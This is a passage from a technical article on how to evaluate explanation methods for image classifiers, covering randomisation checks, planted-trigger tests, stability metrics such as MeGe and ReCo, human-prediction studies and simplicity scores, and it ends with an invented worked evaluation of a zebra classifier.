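$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

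Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a score of 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. If an explainer returns new random noise each time, its heatmaps have a covariance of about 0, so it gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which partly explains why they score so well.

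The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the layers below intact. If those lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of equal size, then by a theorem of Binder and colleagues, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive total. In ResNet-34, connections that skip the randomised layer also preserve much of the output, so a faithful explanation should barely change.

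Binder and colleagues also compared the results with those of a removal test that replaces image regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on this test than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three under randomisation. Several members of the group helped develop LRP, and removal tests have their own faults, so this doesn't settle which explainer is better. The two results are compatible, because a heatmap that outlines the animal can mark pixels whose removal lowers the class score without showing why the network chose "zebra" over "horse".

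Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should be used only as a yes-or-no check of whether the explanation depends on the weights. They suggest comparing only the regions that the intact layers respond to and excluding anything that passes through skip connections, but acknowledge that these changes are hard to define for every architecture. Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two other changes to the test. One reduces noise by averaging over several samples before comparing heatmaps. The other replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the heatmap becomes when the whole network is randomised.

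The original version is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which studies a non-convolutional network, compares absolute ranks before and after randomisation. It takes the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. If Binder and colleagues are right, low similarity supports only the weaker claim that the heatmap depends on the weights.

For an explanation of a single layer, the result of a randomisation test depends on which weights are randomised. ICE fits its concept directions to the feature map alone, so randomising the head should change the importances but not the directions. Randomising the feature extractor and refitting should change both. Eigen CAM uses only the feature map, so changing the head can't alter its heatmaps. The heatmaps may correctly show the main patterns in the layer, but they can't explain why the head preferred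 one class to another.

### Planting the right answer

An explainer can depend on the network's weights and still give wrong explanations. To detect this, researchers need cases where they know the right explanation, and one way to get such cases is to construct them.

In 2023, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes. Each class is a combination of five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The drawing program can omit a part without leaving a hole in the image. Researchers remove each part in turn, record the drop in the class score, and compare the ranking of the parts by drop with the explainer's ranking by importance. If the tail matters most and the wings second, an explainer that swaps only these two gets a rank correlation of 0.9. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explainers this way.

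In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained an ImageNet classifier to respond to 12 hidden triggers, such as a small patch that makes the network give a particular wrong class. They applied 16 heatmap methods to real photographs that contained triggers, and the methods often failed to reveal the triggers. They also tested seven methods that generate images of what the network responds to, because someone looking for an unknown fault has no photograph that shows it.

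Half of Lago and colleagues' 150 synthetic mammograms contain one lesion at a known place. Heatmaps from Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see what each contributes, matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's did. The lesions are a weaker kind of planted answer, because a detector might find a lesion from the tissue around it, so the lesion's location doesn't show which pixels the detector uses.

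Success on planted answers may not fully carry over to what networks learn by themselves. Networks do learn planted triggers through ordinary training, without anyone setting their weights by hand. But designers choose triggers that are easy to describe and that determine the class almost alone, while a zebra classifier may combine dozens of weak, overlapping cues. The test also can't check an account of the network's internal steps, because Casper and colleagues know that a patch causes the wrong class but not which channels detect it. Failure is more informative than success, because an explainer that misses a strong, isolated trigger is unlikely to find a weak one spread over many channels.

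### Stability and the constant explanation

Stability tests can be run without knowing the correct explanation, because they only measure how much an explanation changes when it should stay the same. When Lago and colleagues changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the similarity of the heatmaps varied notably while the detector's accuracy stayed the same. They consider stability the first thing to test.

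However, stability alone is easy to achieve, since an explainer that returns the same heatmap for every image is perfectly stable. Stability measures can also miss serious damage to the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) computed max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation that a small change in the input can cause, while randomising an image classifier layer by layer. Max-sensitivity remained almost constant, although infidelity rose sharply from the second or third layer onwards.

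Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, change the training data instead of the input. They divide the images into five parts and train five networks, each without one part. For every image, they compare the heatmap from the network that never saw it with the heatmaps from the other four. The distance δ between two heatmaps is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. Distances go into a set S₌ if both networks classify the image correctly and into a set S≠ if only one does. The mean generalisability is

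$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S_=|} \sum_{\delta \in S_=} \delta \right)^{-1}$$

A high value means that networks that classify an image correctly also have similar explanations for it. The relative consistency, ReCo, measures how well a threshold γ separates the two sets:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_\gamma \left( \frac{|\{\delta \in S_= : \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta \le \gamma\}|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in S_{\neq} : \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S : \delta > \gamma\}|} - 1 \right)$$

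S combines the two sets. Suppose S₌ contains 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and S≠ contains 0.35, 0.6 and 0.7. The mean of S₌ is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3, or 0.77. With the threshold at 0.4, three of the four distances at or below it come from S₌, and both distances above it come from S≠. ReCo is therefore 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75, since no other threshold gives a higher value.

An edge detector would have a MeGe of 1, because it gives the same heatmap whichever network it is explaining. ReCo detects this problem, because the distances between the detector's heatmaps are all zero, so no threshold can separate the two sets.

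Fel and colleagues tested explainers on ResNet-50 networks for 50 ImageNet classes, with μFidelity computed on pixels as the fidelity measure:

| Explainer | μFidelity | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| RISE | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad have almost the same fidelity, but SmoothGrad's heatmaps for two networks differ nearly as much when both networks are right as when one is wrong.

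Fel and colleagues then degraded the networks by adding noise to up to 30% of their layers or training them with up to 30% of the labels wrong. MeGe and ReCo scores fell, while fidelity hardly changed. Fidelity isn't designed to evaluate the network, so a high score doesn't show that the network relies on patterns that hold for other images.

The weakness of both measures is that their scores depend on the networks as much as on the explainer. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 when Fel and colleagues replaced the ResNets with networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. Correct explanations of two accurate networks can also differ, which lowers MeGe. Both measures require training five new networks, so they can't evaluate an explanation of the one network already in use.

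Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, works with a single network and tests it layer by layer. If switching off a channel changes the prediction, it should also change the explanation, and if it doesn't change the prediction, the explanation should stay much the same. The procedure for one convolutional layer is as follows:

1. Switch off a random set of channels, then record the change in the network's confidence and the rank correlation between the new heatmap and the original.
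2. Repeat with 10,000 random sets.
3. Give each channel a score for its effect on the prediction and another for its effect on the explanation, by adding up the results over the sets.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of scores.

An explanation that never changes gains nothing on this test, because no channel has any effect on it. On a small network for handwritten digits, the average correlation over all layers was 0.32 for Integrated Gradients, 0.29 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.14 for Grad-CAM. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average was lower by 0.25 for Integrated Gradients and by 0.27 for Guided Backpropagation, putting both below 0.1. The correlations were higher for convolutional layers than for fully connected ones.

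These results nearly reverse those of the randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passes and Guided Backpropagation fails. Tan acknowledges that switching off many channels at once gives the rest of the network unfamiliar inputs. Comparing heatmaps by rank is also a problem. If losing a channel halves every region's contribution to the zebra score, the prediction may change completely while the order of the regions stays the same, and a correct heatmap would then count as insensitive.

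### Whether people can predict the network

None of these tests measures whether an explanation is useful to a reader. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could understand their concepts, but someone can recognise "stripes" in a set of example images and still not know how the network will classify a striped blanket.

Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied photographs together with the classifier's decisions and heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on new photographs. For example, if people who never saw a heatmap predicted 70% of the decisions correctly and people who studied heatmaps predicted 84%, the heatmaps would have improved accuracy by a fifth. With 1,150 participants, Colin and colleagues found that common fidelity measures were a poor guide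 to which explainers helped people. How much an explainer helped also varied widely between tasks and data sets.

That variation is the method's main weakness, because a result for one pair of animals may not hold for another. A lack of improvement is also ambiguous, because the heatmaps may be wrong, they may be right but hard to read, or people may already predict the network well without them.

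Asking people whether an explanation looks good takes less work than testing what they can predict from it, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Tan had 21 people rate heatmaps for a non-convolutional classifier from 0 to 10, and the ratings partly matched the sensitivity scores. Because the participants didn't predict anything, a plausible but false heatmap could get a high rating.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) replace the person with a fixed calculation. For models of tabular data, they add up the effects that an explanation gives each feature and compare the total with the model's output on new cases. Only one constant in the calculation adapts to the data. SHAP explanations reproduced 80% of the variance in the outputs and LIME explanations 54%. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the effects between feature values, SHAP's score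 fell to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the average. They point out that the calculation measures how much information an explanation contains, and that an explanation spread over forty features could score well but be useless to a person.

### Simplicity as a constraint

A complete copy of the network would pass both the randomisation test and a fidelity test, so an evaluation also has to consider the size of the explanation. It can score simplicity separately, usually by how strongly the importances concentrate on a few features.

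Selbæk and Hammer show that treating such scores as measures of quality is dangerous. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling effects, then recorded how often each metric rated the intact version better. Random ratings would favor the intact version half the time.

| Metric | Prefers the intact explanation |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% |
| Prediction from the explanation | 96.7% |
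| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% |
| Complexity | 32.4% |

Faithfulness correlation is the tabular counterpart of μFidelity. Sparseness and complexity both score explanations higher when their importances are more concentrated. They usually rated the damaged explanation as better, because noise tends to inflate the effect of some feature at random, which increases concentration. Infidelity did well against noise but rated the shuffled explanation as better in about two cases out of three, since shuffling leaves the sizes of the effects intact. These results come from tabular models, but concentration is calculated the same way for channels and concepts.

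Another option is to combine size and performance in one number. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, use

$$\text{EPC} = \frac{k}{100} \times \frac{P_{\text{bottom removed}} - P_{\text{top removed}}}{P}$$

P is the network's accuracy on intact inputs. The other two are its accuracies after removing the k% of features that the explanation ranks lowest, and after removing the rest instead. Suppose P is 90%, and accuracy is 81% without the bottom 80% of features and 36% without the top 20%. The coefficient is then 0.8 × (0.81 − 0.36)/0.9 = 0.4. The factor k/100 gives higher scores to explanations that need few features, but the exact weight it gives to simplicity is arbitrary. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that higher scores correlated with closer agreement with regions that people had marked on ImageNet photographs,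 which is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

It is simpler to compare only explanations of one size, fixed in advance. Reporting fidelity at several sizes lets readers choose a level of detail they can use.

### A worked evaluation

The following evaluation is invented. A network like ResNet-50 sorts animal photographs into 100 classes, and a conservation group wants to know why it recognises zebras. An explainer describes the network's last feature map with ten concepts per class. For a typical zebra, the largest contributions to the zebra score come from stripes (4 points), legs (2) and grass (1).

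The group decides before testing that ten concepts is the limit and writes down what counts as a pass. It starts with the two cheapest tests, and continues only if the explanation passes both:

1. **Fidelity.** The group predicts all the class scores of new photographs from the concepts and the stated importances, and compares the resulting probabilities with the network's. If the classes match but the probabilities are far off, the importances are probably wrong, though the concepts may be worth keeping. If the classes don't match either, the explanation has left out too much.
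2. **Randomisation.** The group randomises the head and recomputes the importances, then randomises the feature extractor and refits the concepts. Importances that stay the same don't describe the head. Concepts that stay the same probably reflect the photographs instead of the network.

The group then runs three tests that take more work. In the planted-trigger test, it trains a copy of the network on photographs in which every image with a yellow square is labelled "zebra", and checks whether the explainer lists the square as an important concept. In the stability test, it fits the concepts separately to two halves of the zebra photographs and checks whether the two sets of concepts match. In the human-prediction test, it asks people to predict the network's answers for unusual photographs, such as zebras in a snowy zoo and striped blankets. The explanation passes if people who have studied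 it predict more accurately than people who have seen only the network's answers to other photographs.

| Trigger found | Concepts stable | People predict better | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The explanation is fit for predicting the network on photographs like these. Interchange interventions at earlier layers can now test how the network computes the concepts. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The concepts may be right but too hard to use. Try fewer concepts or clearer example images. |
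| Yes | No | Yes | Several sets of concepts are useful. The group shouldn't claim that the network uses this particular set. |
| Yes | No | No | The explainer finds strong signals, but the rest of the list depends on the sample. Fit it to more photographs. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The explanation helps with ordinary patterns, but the explainer isn't suitable for finding hidden faults. |
| No | Yes | No | The explainer may be finding whatever is most common in zebra photographs, which would be stable but uninformative. |
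| No | No | Yes | The explanation may help only by drawing attention to obvious cues. Test it against a false explanation. |
| No | No | No | Discard the explanation, despite its fidelity. |

The false explanation could have the same ten concepts and example images but shuffled importances, so that grass appears to contribute 4 points and stripes 1. If people predict the network's output equally well with this version, the importances did not help them, and any benefit came from the images.
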